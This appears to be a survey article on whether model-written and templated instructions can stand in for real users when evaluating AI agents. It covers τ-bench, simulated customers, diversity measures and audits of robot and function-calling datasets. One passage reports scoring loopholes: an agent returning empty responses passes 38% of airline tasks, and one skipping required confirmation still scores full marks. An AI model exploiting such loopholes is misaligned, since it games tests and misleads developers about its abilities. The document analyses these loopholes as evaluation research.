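# Language-model-generated instructions as a substitute for human instructions in agent evaluation

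## How generated instructions are used to test agents, and what they must reproduce

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling software tools or moving a robot arm. Developers test agents by giving them tasks with known correct outcomes and counting how many the agents complete. In many current tests, a language model writes the instructions for these tasks, or a program produces them by filling the gaps in a fixed sentence. Both kinds are generated instructions.

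Generated instructions are cheap to produce and let a developer run the same test thousands of times. It is less clear whether the scores predict how well an agent will work with real users, who leave things out, change their minds, write in dialects, and use idioms and cultural references. An agent can do well on tidy requests and badly on requests like these, and a test made only of tidy requests will not reveal the problem. Most of the direct evidence on how much this matters dates from 2026, is in English, and covers few domains, mainly customer service.

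### What an agent evaluation consists of

Most current agents consist of a language model and a "harness" (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The harness is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls and feeds the results back to the model until the task ends.

To evaluate an agent, a developer needs a task, an instruction, an environment and a scoring rule. The task is a change the agent should make or a fact it should find, and the instruction is the text that describes the task to the agent. The environment might be a shop's database with tools to read and edit it. After the agent finishes, the developer uses the scoring rule to check whether it succeeded. The agent's success rate is the share of tasks on which it succeeds.

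*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and set two conditions for trusting one. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity holds when the scoring rule reports success exactly when the agent succeeded. The paper's ten checks on task validity cover tools, environments and implementation errors, but none covers whether a user would phrase the request as the benchmark does. Wording directly affects task validity. If an agent can return a parcel when one customer asks but fails when another words the request differently, a benchmark that states the task in a single wording (its canonical instruction) measures the ability only for that wording.

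### One retail task from start to finish

Much of the later evidence concerns *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves a retail or airline customer played by a language model. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. A short hidden paragraph sets out these wishes and ends with a short description of her character: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

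Only the simulated user, the language model that plays Davis, receives this paragraph. The agent has the shop's policy document and a set of tools, and it learns what she wants from the messages that the simulated user writes turn by turn. To succeed it has to do roughly the following:

1. Find her record and open the order.
2. Apply the rule that a delivered order can go through one return or one exchange, which means she cannot have both.
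3. Work out the two savings, $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange, and tell her.
4. Call the return tool with the right order number, item number and credit card.

When the simulated user ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The reward is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where each factor is 0 or 1, so an agent that makes the correct return but omits one of the amounts scores 0.

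Under this rule the score depends on the end state, so the conversation can take any course and nobody has to read it. But Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could issue the return without asking for confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still score 1. Zhu and colleagues found a more serious flaw in the airline tasks, where an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of them because some customers ask for things the policy forbids and the correct final database is the unchanged one. This matters for the study of wording, since an agent that does nothing because it cannot understand a customer's message gets the same credit on those tasks as one that understood and rightly refused.

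People wrote the hidden paragraph, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, looked at what went wrong and reworded it until only one outcome was possible. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to find suspicious ones. When they examined 40 failed conversations of a later agent, they traced four to typos or ambiguity in the paragraph and fixed those too. Removing ambiguity makes sense for a benchmark, since an ambiguous task has no single end state to check against. But real requests are often ambiguous, and the rewording was based partly on what one particular model misread. Yao and colleagues acknowledge an implicit bias from this tuning.

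τ-bench introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of $k$ runs. The best agent it tested in 2024 solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single run but fewer than 25% in all of eight runs. Those scores are now out of date, but the source of the variation between runs still matters. The simulated user's messages differed only because the program sampled them at random from one model prompted with the same paragraph. Eight successes in a row therefore show that an agent can handle eight variations of one simulated user's messages, which is a weaker result than handling eight different customers.

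### Where the words come from

The most direct source of instructions is people. They may be actual users, whose requests a company has logged, or participants whom researchers pay to attempt an assigned task.

Templates take the least effort to produce instructions. A developer writes a sentence frame and a program fills the gaps. For instance, *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (2024) tests an agent in a small grid world using five frames, with 200 episodes for each, or 1,000 in total. One frame is "Go to" followed by the name of an object. Template-based augmentation similarly enlarges an existing set of instructions by filling slots or rewording items to a pattern.

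A language model can also write a fixed set of instructions in advance. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how training data shifted from collections in which people wrote every instruction to collections that models wrote with little human labour. They attribute the shift to the large amount of human work that the earlier collections required. In their example for agents, one model invents a user who asks about the weekend weather in Leiden and whether to bring an umbrella, along with a forecasting tool and the right answer. Another model acts as the agent, and a checking step removes faulty records.

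The remaining source is the simulated user of τ-bench, which reacts to what the agent does. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that the most common way to simulate a user is now to tell a general-purpose assistant model to act as one. In τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, the simulated user can also call tools, as a customer would when following a technician's advice (described in *MUA-RL*, 2025). *T1-Bench* (2026) extends user simulation to many service domains and needs no human at run time.

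In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2023) describe a simulator as a function that takes the task, the system, the user's characteristics and the interaction history, and returns the user's next action. In the Mei Davis task, the paragraph describes the task in detail, but the only characteristics it gives her are a name, a postcode, a mood and a preference for brevity. It doesn't specify her dialect, her age or the expressions she grew up with, so these depend on the model's own habits of phrasing. Some developers specify more of the user's characteristics by adding a persona prompt, an instruction that describes the kind of person to play.

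### Why developers generate instructions

The obvious reason to use generated instructions is money. At 2024 prices, the agent in τ-bench cost $0.38 per retail task and the simulated customer $0.23, or about $70 for one pass through the 115 tasks. (The paper gives a figure of around $200 per pass, which fits three passes better.) The extra cost of using human participants grows as the differences under study get smaller. Distinguishing an agent that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 76% of the time, at the usual statistical standards, takes around 1,700 independent conversations with each. Gao, Galley and Li noted in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) that human tests often end inconclusively for this reason, and that they allow a comparison of only a few systems.

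Balog and Zhai's main argument for simulation is repeatability. People learn from doing a task and do it differently the next time, so an experiment with people can't be repeated exactly. They think simulation may be the only way to get reproducible experiments on interactive systems. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker for language models than for older simulators, because a provider can update the model and so change the simulated user even if the benchmark stays the same. They would use simulation to narrow down the candidates before human tests, not to replace those tests.

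Developers use generated text for both training and testing, but its success in training does not show that it is suitable for testing. Artificial requests are useful for training if a model learns well from them, even if no one would write them. Balog and Zhai make a similar point when they say that the usefulness of simulated data for training may depend little on how realistic the simulator is. In a test, however, the text stands in for the users about whom the developer wants to draw a conclusion.

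### From grammars to simulated customers

Simulated users are older than large language models. A common design from the 2000s, which Gao and colleagues describe, starts from a randomly generated goal, such as buying three tickets for tomorrow's showing of a Batman film and finding out the cinema and starting time. The program keeps the user's pending intentions in a stack, called an agenda, and takes the top one at each turn. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) kept the agenda and added a neural network that turned each intention into a sentence. Experts had to write the rules for such simulators, work that *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) called labour-intensive and error-prone. Gao and colleagues also report that dialogue systems closely adapted to one simulator often did poorly with another simulator or with people, a risk that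 concerns agent testing today.

Research on agents that follow instructions in a simulated world relied on artificial language. In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) wrote a small grammar for commands such as "put a ball next to the blue door". They chose it over natural language to control exactly what each instruction meant and to produce as much data as they wanted. A program could then check whether the agent had followed the instruction.

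The grammar allows $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ different instructions. It has four actions, four kinds of object, six colours and four phrases for location, which combine into 59,360 single commands, most of them of the "put this next to that" type. The grammar can join up to four commands with "and", "then" and "after you", and nearly all the instructions are such combinations. They all draw on a vocabulary of a few dozen words.

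Two years later Dzmitry Bahdanau, one of BabyAI's creators, co-wrote a critique of this kind of benchmark, *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020). They borrowed from psychology the notion of ecological validity, the degree to which findings hold in naturally occurring situations, and listed five ways in which benchmarks for language interfaces fall short of it. The first was synthetic language. They argued that grammars either cover little of the language or produce sentences that people struggle to understand, and that templates contain only the pronouns their writers happened to include. Findings on such benchmarks might therefore not represent practical progress.

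The word "might" is appropriate because the paper argues from examples and does not measure a gap itself. Its best example involves questions written by people, not synthetic language. To build a well-known set of questions about photographs, inspired partly by the needs of blind people, researchers asked sighted crowd workers to stump a "smart robot". Another team later collected questions from blind people. Those questions were more conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% of them required reading text in the picture. Models of the time struggled with them.

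Human authorship does not guarantee realistic instructions either. In a data set of restaurant and hotel bookings, recruits followed a written script. One asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", taking much of the wording from the script. De Vries and colleagues remark that a customer without a script would more likely have typed "Chinese restaurant". They advised beginning with small, realistic test sets and using artificial data only for training, where quantity matters more.

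Language models have since dealt with the half of the complaint about fluency, including the pronouns. Yao and colleagues describe their simulated customers' messages as natural-sounding, but do not measure this. Fluency does not solve the other half, coverage, because a message can be in good English and still be one that a given group of customers would never send. Balog and Zhai already warned of simulated "superusers" who know more than the average person and whose answers are too perfect and vary less than people's.

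### Three claims a test may support

How much of this matters depends on what a developer wants to conclude.

Generated instructions must meet the highest standard when they are used to predict an agent's success rate with real users, for example that it will complete 71% of customers' requests. They must contain the various kinds of request in about the proportions in which users make them, and each kind must be as hard for the agent as when it comes from a real user. Gul and colleagues describe two ways a simulated user can fall short. If it leaves out part of the task, the agent appears to fail when the simulator is at fault, and if it does not behave as people do, the result may not transfer to real users. There is reason to doubt that current practice meets the standard, since the measured success rate changes with the choice of simulator. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed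 and changed only the model that played the customer, and the success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks differed by nearly nine percentage points between two versions of the same company's model.

A developer choosing between two agents only needs to know which is better. A simulator can be far too easy and still show this, as long as its errors don't favour one agent over the other. An error that raises both scores by ten points, for example, doesn't change their order. Balog and Zhai treat agreement on the order of systems as a separate and often sufficient test of a simulator. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) does the same with Kendall's $\tau$ (unrelated to the benchmark), which compares the number of agent pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026),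 which compares simulators with 451 people, still describes simulators as valuable for broad comparisons of models, though any claim about real users needs its own check with humans.

A developer may also want to test whether an agent serves different groups of users equally well, for example whether speakers of one dialect get their refunds as often as speakers of another. A simulator could predict the overall success rate to within a percentage point and still be useless for this purpose, because a minority with a much worse experience hardly changes the average. The test needs text that represents each group separately, and a small group may need many more items than its share of the customers would suggest.

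### The mix of requests

The relation between the claims becomes clearer with a formula. Sort requests into kinds, and let $p_k$ be the share of real requests that are of kind $k$ and $s_k$ the agent's success rate on that kind. Then its expected success with real users is

$$S = \sum_k p_k \, s_k .$$

A test replaces the shares $p_k$ with its own shares $q_k$. If its text is easier or harder than real text of the same kind, it also replaces $s_k$. The example below ignores this second problem for now and assumes just two kinds, plain requests and requests in dialect or with idioms. Its success rates are invented.

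| | Plain requests | Dialect or idiomatic requests | Users with a 70/30 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| Agent B | 76% | 70% | 74.2% |

With these users B is the better agent, since its average success rate is $0.7 \times 76 + 0.3 \times 70 = 74.2$ percent and A's is $0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 50 = 71$ percent. A test with only plain requests ranks A first, 80% to 76%, because it overstates A's success by nine points and B's by less than two. The test also doesn't measure differences between groups, although A's success drops by 30 points from plain requests to the other kind and B's drops by six.

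A leads by four points on plain requests and trails by 20 on those with dialect or idiom, so the ranking flips only when more than one request in six is of the harder kind. For a service where dialect and idiom turn up in 5% of messages, the plain test picks the right agent. Whether it is safe to rely on the plain test therefore depends on facts about the users that the benchmark does not contain.

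Adding more plain requests does not show which agent is better for the 70/30 users. With 100 requests, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about six points, and a careful developer would call the result a draw. With 10,000, it falls to about 0.6 points, which puts A's four-point lead beyond reasonable doubt, but A is still the wrong choice for those users. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same point about safety tests, that statistical power does not fix an evaluation whose prompts fail to represent deployment. The error bars that careful developers report do not cover this mismatch. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, they describe uncertainty about a larger, imaginary population of questions from which the test's questions came. If a template or a model wrote the questions, that population is everything the same template or model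 could have written.

Even within that population, a large test may be less informative than its size suggests, because items from one source resemble each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error. The usual correction from survey statistics multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, for groups of $m$ items whose results correlate at $\rho$. The 1,000 grid-world episodes have 200 to each frame. If results within a frame correlated at only 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 20.9, and the 1,000 episodes would give about as much precision as 48 independent ones.

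Having too few requests of one kind in a test is a smaller problem than having none. Suppose the test has 1,000 items, 50 of them in dialect or with idioms. The raw scores still favour A, 78.5% to 75.7%. But a developer who has labelled the items can compute each agent's success rate on each kind, weight the rates by each kind's share among real users, and on average rank the agents correctly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish scores reweighted in this way for a few typical deployments. The estimates are rough, because 50 items leave a standard error of about seven points on each agent's success rate with the harder kind. Adding more items of that kind would reduce the error. The method also assumes that the 50 items are as hard as what real speakers write, and someone has to check that with real speakers.

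If the generated set contains no instructions of a certain kind, there is no success rate for that kind to reweight. Templates cannot produce some kinds at all. For example, none of BabyAI's $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ instructions contains the word "grab". A language model may still produce a missing kind, but rarely. If 1,000 generated requests include no dialect, the model's rate of producing it under that prompt is probably below 0.3%, so collecting 50 examples with the same prompt would probably take more than 16,000 requests. The developer has to either change the prompt and check whether the results resemble what speakers of the dialect write, or ask the speakers for instructions.

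## Counts of words and sentence patterns in templated and model-written instructions

The easiest way to find out what a set of generated instructions leaves out is to count its different sentences, words and grammatical patterns. Researchers have made such counts for robot commands, requests to software agents and many other kinds of text. The counts show that templates produce very narrow language. The results for text written by language models are more mixed and depend a good deal on which kind of variety the researchers counted.

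### How a template multiplies sentences

If a developer fills the template "Put the [colour] [object] on the [place]" from lists of 6 colours, 10 objects and 8 places, each a single word, it produces $6 \times 10 \times 8 = 480$ different sentences. They use $6 + 10 + 8 = 24$ filler words plus "put", "the" and "on", for a total of 27 words, and all 480 have the same grammatical pattern.

The number of sentences grows with the product of the list lengths, but the number of words grows only with their sum. If the developer doubles all three lists, the frame yields 3,840 sentences from 51 words, still with one pattern. Reporting only the number of sentences would show an eightfold gain and leave out the small vocabulary and the single pattern.

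The sentences are also very similar. Any two share at least four of their seven words, "put the … on the", and chance matches in the slots raise the average overlap to about 63%. A program could interpret all 480 correctly without using grammar, just by looking for one colour word, one object word and one place word. It would fail on "the red cup goes on the table, next to the other one", which a person might well say.

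Adding a second frame, such as "Could you move the [colour] [object] to the [place]", increases variety more than adding fillers does, because it adds a new sentence pattern. But each frame adds only one pattern, and someone has to think of it. BabyAI's grammar is much larger but has the same limitation.

### Why a model's rewordings start the same way

Instead of writing more frames, the developer could ask a language model to reword each of the 480 sentences. The model picks each word at random according to probabilities it learned in training. Suppose that with this prompt it starts 40% of its rewordings with "Could you", 30% with "Please", 20% with "Move" and 10% with "I need" (the numbers are invented). Each rewording is usually a separate request that doesn't include the other 479, so an opening the model has already used 150 times is as likely as before. About 192 of the 480 rewordings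 will start with "Could you". In a set of 48,000, about 19,200 will, so a larger set doesn't reduce the share.

Sampling settings can make model-written instructions more repetitive. Developers often set the temperature $T$ below 1, which raises each probability $p$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If we treat the opening as a single choice, a temperature of 0.6 raises the share of "Could you" from 40% to 49% and cuts the share of "I need" from 10% to 5%.

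Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, found repetition in the values used in requests rather than in their openings. They repeatedly asked a model for values at a temperature of 1. Of the 20 currency values, 17 included "USD", and 16 of the 20 TikTok usernames were "john_doe".

*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) tested persona prompts on shopping queries written by several models and found almost no effect on variety. The prompts changed the share of two-word sequences that were distinct by no more than 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1. Explicit instructions about syntax had a much larger effect on average, but only two models produced far more varied queries. Three stayed close to their default phrasing, and one became more repetitive.

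### What the measures count

The *share of unique sentences* is the number of different sentences divided by the total. This measure detects only exact repetition, so even the 480 sentences built from templates score 100%.

*Vocabulary size* is the number of different words in a set of instructions. It tends to grow with the amount of text, which makes sets of different sizes hard to compare. Dividing by the total number of words overcorrects, because common words recur and the ratio falls as a text gets longer. Many researchers therefore average the ratio over short windows of, for instance, 50 words.

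The *compression ratio* uses an ordinary file-compression program, which replaces repeated strings with short references to their first occurrence. Repetitive text shrinks more. If the ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, a high number means repetitive text. (Greenstein and colleagues divide the other way round, so in their results a high number means varied text.)

*Word overlap between pairs* compares two sentences at a time. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words and the sentences have $m$ and $n$, the overlap is $2L/(m+n)$. Researchers then average this overlap over many random pairs.

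*Similarity of parse trees* measures how alike sentences are in grammar, mostly regardless of their vocabulary. A parser turns each sentence into a tree that shows how words group into phrases and phrases into larger ones, and a program counts the pieces that two trees share.

### The audit of robot instructions

*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study to apply these measures to instructions. It audits five data sets for training and testing vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For comparison, it includes two robotics sets with more emphasis on language and three general sets for training language and image models to follow instructions. The table gives the results for six of the ten.

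| Set | Distinct sentences (share of total) | Different words | Compression ratio | Word overlap | Tree similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (templated kitchen commands) | 577 (0.02%) | 49 | 118.2 | 0.19 | 5.1% |
| LIBERO (simulated robot tasks) | 112 (1.7%) | 79 | 134.9 | 0.38 | 12.2% |
| Language Table (moving blocks on a table) | 127,370 (1.8%) | 928 | 56.6 | 0.29 | 9.2% |
| SCOUT (people directing a robot by speech) | 8,795 (39%) | 1,631 | 4.9 | 0.07 | 1.9% |
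| Alpaca (written by a language model) | 52,996 (99.8%) | 18,141 | 3.2 | 0.10 | 3.7% |
| OASST2 (written by volunteers and other contributors) | 39,301 (93%) | 35,445 | 2.8 | 0.05 | 2.3% |

RT-1 has 3.7 million instructions, but only 577 are distinct, and these are built from 49 words. Wanna and colleagues list all 49. Six are verbs (pick, place, move, open, close and knock), and many of the rest name groceries, such as "jalapeno", "7up" and "rxbar". The list does not include "the", "please", "not" or "if". A typical command is "move sponge near orange".

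The ratio of 577 to 3.7 million makes RT-1's language look narrower than it is. Training a robot takes many recordings of the same command, with objects in different places, and each recording includes a copy of the instruction. This repetition largely explains why under 2% of sentences are unique in each of the five robot-training sets. It also inflates the compression ratios, since a few hundred short sentences could not shrink by a factor of 118 unless the file contained many copies of each. The counts of 577 commands and 49 words are better evidence of narrow language because extra copies don't affect them. Wanna and colleagues acknowledge that even these counts partly reflect the cost of props and of training new tasks.

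Templates aren't the only cause of narrow language. Wanna and colleagues class the commands in Language Table as natural and open-ended, and it has over 200 times as many distinct commands as RT-1. Yet two random commands from Language Table have more words in common than two from RT-1, presumably because there are few different things to say about sliding coloured blocks around a table. Language Table's commands are spread more evenly across part-of-speech sequences than those of any other robotics set in the audit, but only LIBERO does worse on tree similarity. Reporting just one of these measures could therefore make Language Table look either varied or monotonous.

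Negations and conditions are almost absent from the five robot-training sets. Wanna and colleagues searched for negations ("the apple that is not rotten") and conditions ("if you have picked up the apple, wash it"), mostly with keywords and grammatical cues, and checked samples by hand. Among about 140,000 distinct commands, they found 53 with a negation and eight with a condition. Three of the sets, RT-1, LIBERO and TacoPlay, had neither. SCOUT, a much smaller set in which people talked to a robot freely, had 122 negations and 85 conditions. That is still only about 1% of its distinct utterances, which suggests that people don't often use these constructions with robots either. But a user who says "not the glass one" usually has a reason, and a test without negation doesn't show how the robot would respond.

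#### Unique sentences that resemble each other

The most useful comparison for model-written text is between Alpaca, whose instructions an OpenAI model wrote starting from 175 example tasks, and OASST2, whose instructions people wrote. Nearly all of Alpaca's sentences are unique, a higher share than in OASST2. But two random sentences from Alpaca overlap twice as much as two from OASST2 (0.10 against 0.05), and their parse trees are more alike. Alpaca also uses about half as many different words, even though it contains more sentences.

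Some of the gap may have other causes. OASST2 includes some very long messages, which add vocabulary and lower the overlap score when one of them is paired with a short message. The two sets also cover different topics, and the model behind Alpaca dates from 2022. Still, the comparison shows that a set can have a high share of unique sentences and be less varied on every other measure in the table.

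In SCOUT, by contrast, only 39% of sentences are unique, because people directing a robot often repeat commands like "turn left ninety degrees". But its pairs overlap less than Alpaca's, and its grammar is the most varied in the audit. Real users repeat themselves, so a developer who removes every duplicate from a test set to increase diversity may make it less realistic.

#### What the audit leaves out, and the remedy it proposes

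Wanna and colleagues deliberately limited the audit to repetition and uniformity and left out sociocultural variety. They noticed some in an informal reading of BRIDGE, another of the robot-training sets, where commands mention a "brinjal" (an aubergine, in Indian English) and a "kadai" (an Indian cooking pan). These are two of BRIDGE's 1,189 distinct words, and each counts the same as "spatula" or "towel". Replacing them with two other kitchen words would leave the vocabulary size unchanged but remove words that some users rely on.

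To broaden the language, the audit recommends using paraphrasing and templates to fill specific gaps, although the same methods produced much of the narrow text. If a set has no negation, a developer can add some with the template "Put the [colour] [object] anywhere except on the [place]". If one pattern dominates, the developer can show a model the counts and ask for sentences with a different structure, and the results with shopping queries suggest that some models would produce them. Wanna and colleagues think it would be better, but more expensive, to collect new data, for example with an interface that prompts people to rephrase as they type.

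Targeted templates work for gaps that the developer can name, such as negation, which is easy to write. It is much harder to write a template for a phrasing the developer has never heard, and counts of the existing text would not show that the phrasing is missing.

### Model-written text compared with human text

Most studies that compare human and model writing use summaries, stories, essays or news, not instructions to agents. They are still relevant because a simulated user is usually a general-purpose model, and its writing habits carry over to its instructions.

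Human text is generally more varied than model text. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries had a wider vocabulary than model summaries in every data set it examined. Human summaries also had deeper sentence structure, and models from different families wrote in similar styles. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured how much each response in a collection overlapped with the others, with 100 meaning no overlap. Human responses scored 89 and synthetic ones 80, with no significant difference between small and large models. But the synthetic responses were three times as long, and longer texts have more chances to overlap, so length may account for part of the gap.

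*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compared the grammar of stories by people with that of stories by six models. Over 99% of the models' sentence structures fell within the range of human ones, so the models wrote plausible English. But between 35% and 75% of human structures fell within a model's range, depending on the model. The second figure matters more for a test. A reader who checks generated sentences one by one will find nothing wrong with them and will not notice the structures that never appear.

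Telling the models to "be as creative as possible" made little difference to their variety.

#### Newer models

One might expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, found the opposite for news. They gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles, had them write the opening paragraph, and analysed the results with a detailed grammar of English that linguists had built by hand. To measure variety they used the Shannon index from ecology,

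$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of construction $i$ among all the constructions in the text. The index is high when a text uses many constructions and uses them fairly evenly.

The journalists had the most varied grammar, followed by models from 2023 and then by newer models trained to follow instructions. The newer models also used a narrower range of grammatical categories, such as "verb that takes a direct object", than the older ones. Sentences of 15 words or fewer made up about a third of the journalists' text and over a third of the older models' text, but only 1% to 4% of the newer models' text. Sentence fragments fell from over 10% to 2%. If simulated customers write like the newer models, they will rarely send a message such as "Chinese restaurant" or "wrong size, refund pls".

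Gude and colleagues had the older models continue a text, but told the newer ones to act as professional journalists and write a paragraph of several sentences. That prompt alone might discourage fragments and short sentences, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the prompt. The study covers only one genre, and its newest models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024.

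Guo and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training, using stories. The training narrowed the models' grammar, in line with the news study, but widened their vocabulary. The two results on words may be compatible, because one study counted distinct words and word sequences and the other grammatical categories of words. The evidence that training narrows grammar is therefore stronger than the evidence that it narrows vocabulary.

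#### Where models come out ahead

Guo and colleagues also had the models write the next turn of everyday dialogues, which is the closest of their five tasks to what a simulated user does. The models' text scored higher than the human reference text on variety of words and of meaning. Their explanation is that the human dialogues came from material for learners of English, which uses common topics and simple words, while the models kept moving the conversation to more complex subjects. A simulated customer that did the same would score well on variety but poorly imitate a person who wants a refund.

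Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, also found more varied vocabulary in model-written text, in this case essays. They gave 240 people an essay question from an English test and gave the same question to four versions of ChatGPT, 30 times each. In a window of 50 words, the people used about 38 or 39 different words on average, and the ChatGPT versions used between 41 and 45. The newer versions were further from the human figure than the older ones.

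In the same results, the number of different words per window had a standard deviation of around 2 among people with the same level of education and language background, but only 0.6 to 0.8 among essays by the same version of ChatGPT. Each ChatGPT essay used more varied words than a typical human essay, but the ChatGPT essays differed much less from each other in this respect. Part of the reason is that each human group consisted of 30 people, while each group of ChatGPT essays came from one model with one prompt. The difference is still relevant to agent evaluation, because a test with a single simulated user also relies on one model with one prompt.

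A model can vary its wording within each message and still produce a thousand messages that resemble each other, so it matters whether a measure is applied within a text or across texts. Variety across messages is more important for testing an agent, because the agent will deal with many users.

This may also explain why collections of instructions are so hard to tell apart by vocabulary alone. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared seven human and eight synthetic sets by measuring how long a stretch of text can run before its words become repetitive. The human sets scored between 58 and 87, and the synthetic sets between 53 and 77. Alpaca, a synthetic set, scored 64, which falls between two collections of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat at 60 and WildChat at 87. On this measure, the choice of human collection matters more than whether people or a model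 wrote the text.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues argue that methods which start from a few example tasks, as Alpaca's did, stay close to the patterns in those examples. Their own method starts from web pages. For each page, a model invents a user and a reason for asking something, then writes the request. The resulting instructions had the widest vocabulary of the eight synthetic sets, but they were also less like what people ask. A Llama model graded instructions on seven criteria, such as being specific and requiring knowledge of a field. About 4% of the human instructions met all seven, compared with 45% of the generated ones before any filtering. This suited the researchers, who wanted demanding training material, but in a test it would mean that the simulated users are far more precise than real ones.

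### Requests for function-calling agents

A function-calling agent answers a request by choosing a software function and filling in its arguments. For example, it might answer a question about what software engineers earn in Melbourne by calling a salary function with the arguments "Software Engineer" and "Melbourne". Greenstein and colleagues examined two collections of synthetic requests for training such agents, ToolACE and APIGen, and a widely used test, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). They argue that the makers of such data concentrated on covering many functions and paid little attention to how requests are worded or which values fill the arguments.

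The first and simplest fix tried was to have a model write four rewordings of each request and keep one at random. This made ToolACE slightly more varied and left APIGen the same or slightly less varied. Swapping in different names and values made ToolACE's arguments a little more varied and APIGen's less varied. Untargeted rewording by a model therefore seems to add little variety, at least to text that a model wrote.

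In their own method, they prompt the model for several candidates at a time, keep the ones that add most to the variety of the set so far, and tell the model what to change in the next round. They produced about 1,800 requests this way. Of four measures that the method had not optimised, their set ranked first on three and a close second to the reworded ToolACE on the fourth. The differences are statistically significant but can be small. For example, two words picked at random from the requests are identical 0.99% of the time in their set and 1.08% of the time in the reworded ToolACE.

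The gain in variety is clearer for arguments. "USD" appears in 11 of 20 currency values sampled from ToolACE, while the new method produced 20 different values, including Norwegian kroner and Thai baht. Greenstein and colleagues suspect that an agent may have memorized the ticker symbols of popular stocks such as Apple but fail on obscure ones, which a test full of popular values would not reveal.

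Yet a set can score as varied and still be odd. Of 20 social-media usernames that the new method generated, at least a dozen refer to Marvel characters, including "ironMan", "gamora_234" and "antMan_shrink". A program that compares strings treats these as very different. Similarly, the paper illustrates its range of wording with five requests for the Melbourne salary figure, and two of them open with the speaker's occupation ("As a career advisor", "As a city planner"). Greenstein and colleagues compared their requests with other English-language data sets for function calling, not with logs of what users type.

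More varied data helped with training. A small Llama model trained on the new set got 85.2% of the BFCL questions right, against 77.8% after training on the same amount of ToolACE and 77.1% after APIGen. But the model trained on APIGen was better at recognising requests that no available function could answer, and at some requests that needed several calls.

### Why variety does not predict a score

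The new set was also much harder. Models trained on ToolACE and APIGen got 47% and 49% of its requests right, compared with 63% or more on the other tests. Varied wording may not account for the whole gap of 15 points or so, because the new set also had rarer argument values, a different mix of tasks, and wrong functions that the researchers had chosen to be confusing. Any of these could have made it harder, and the researchers didn't test them separately.

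Counts of words and sentence patterns cannot show whether generated instructions can replace human ones in an evaluation, because they describe the instructions, not the agent. At most, they help estimate how common each kind of request is. An agent that succeeds equally often on every kind of request will get the same score on a test with one sentence pattern as on a test with a thousand. But if its success rate drops sharply on one rare kind, a set of instructions can look varied on every measure and still miss the problem.

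Word overlap can be higher between instructions with opposite meanings than between instructions with the same meaning. "Put the red cup on the table" and "Don't put the red cup on the table" have an overlap of $14/15$, or 0.93. "Stick the red mug on the table" asks for the same thing as the first sentence but overlaps with it by only 0.71. More variety is not always better either. When Guo and colleagues measured a model at successive stages of training, its vocabulary was most diverse at the start, when it was producing random words.

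To find out whether wording changes a score, a researcher has to reword the instruction without changing the task and run the agent again, as several teams have done with robots. Checking whether users would choose the new wording requires records of what users say.

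## Comparisons with logs of real users

The logs of a deployed system record what people typed in pursuit of their own goals, so they show what people ask for, how much they bother to explain and when they give up. Studies with paid participants can't show any of this when they assign the goal, such as returning Mei Davis's water bottle.

### WildChat

Most of the public comparisons use *WildChat*, a collection of chatbot conversations (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Users needed no account but had to agree twice to the release of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, includes conversations up to July 2025.

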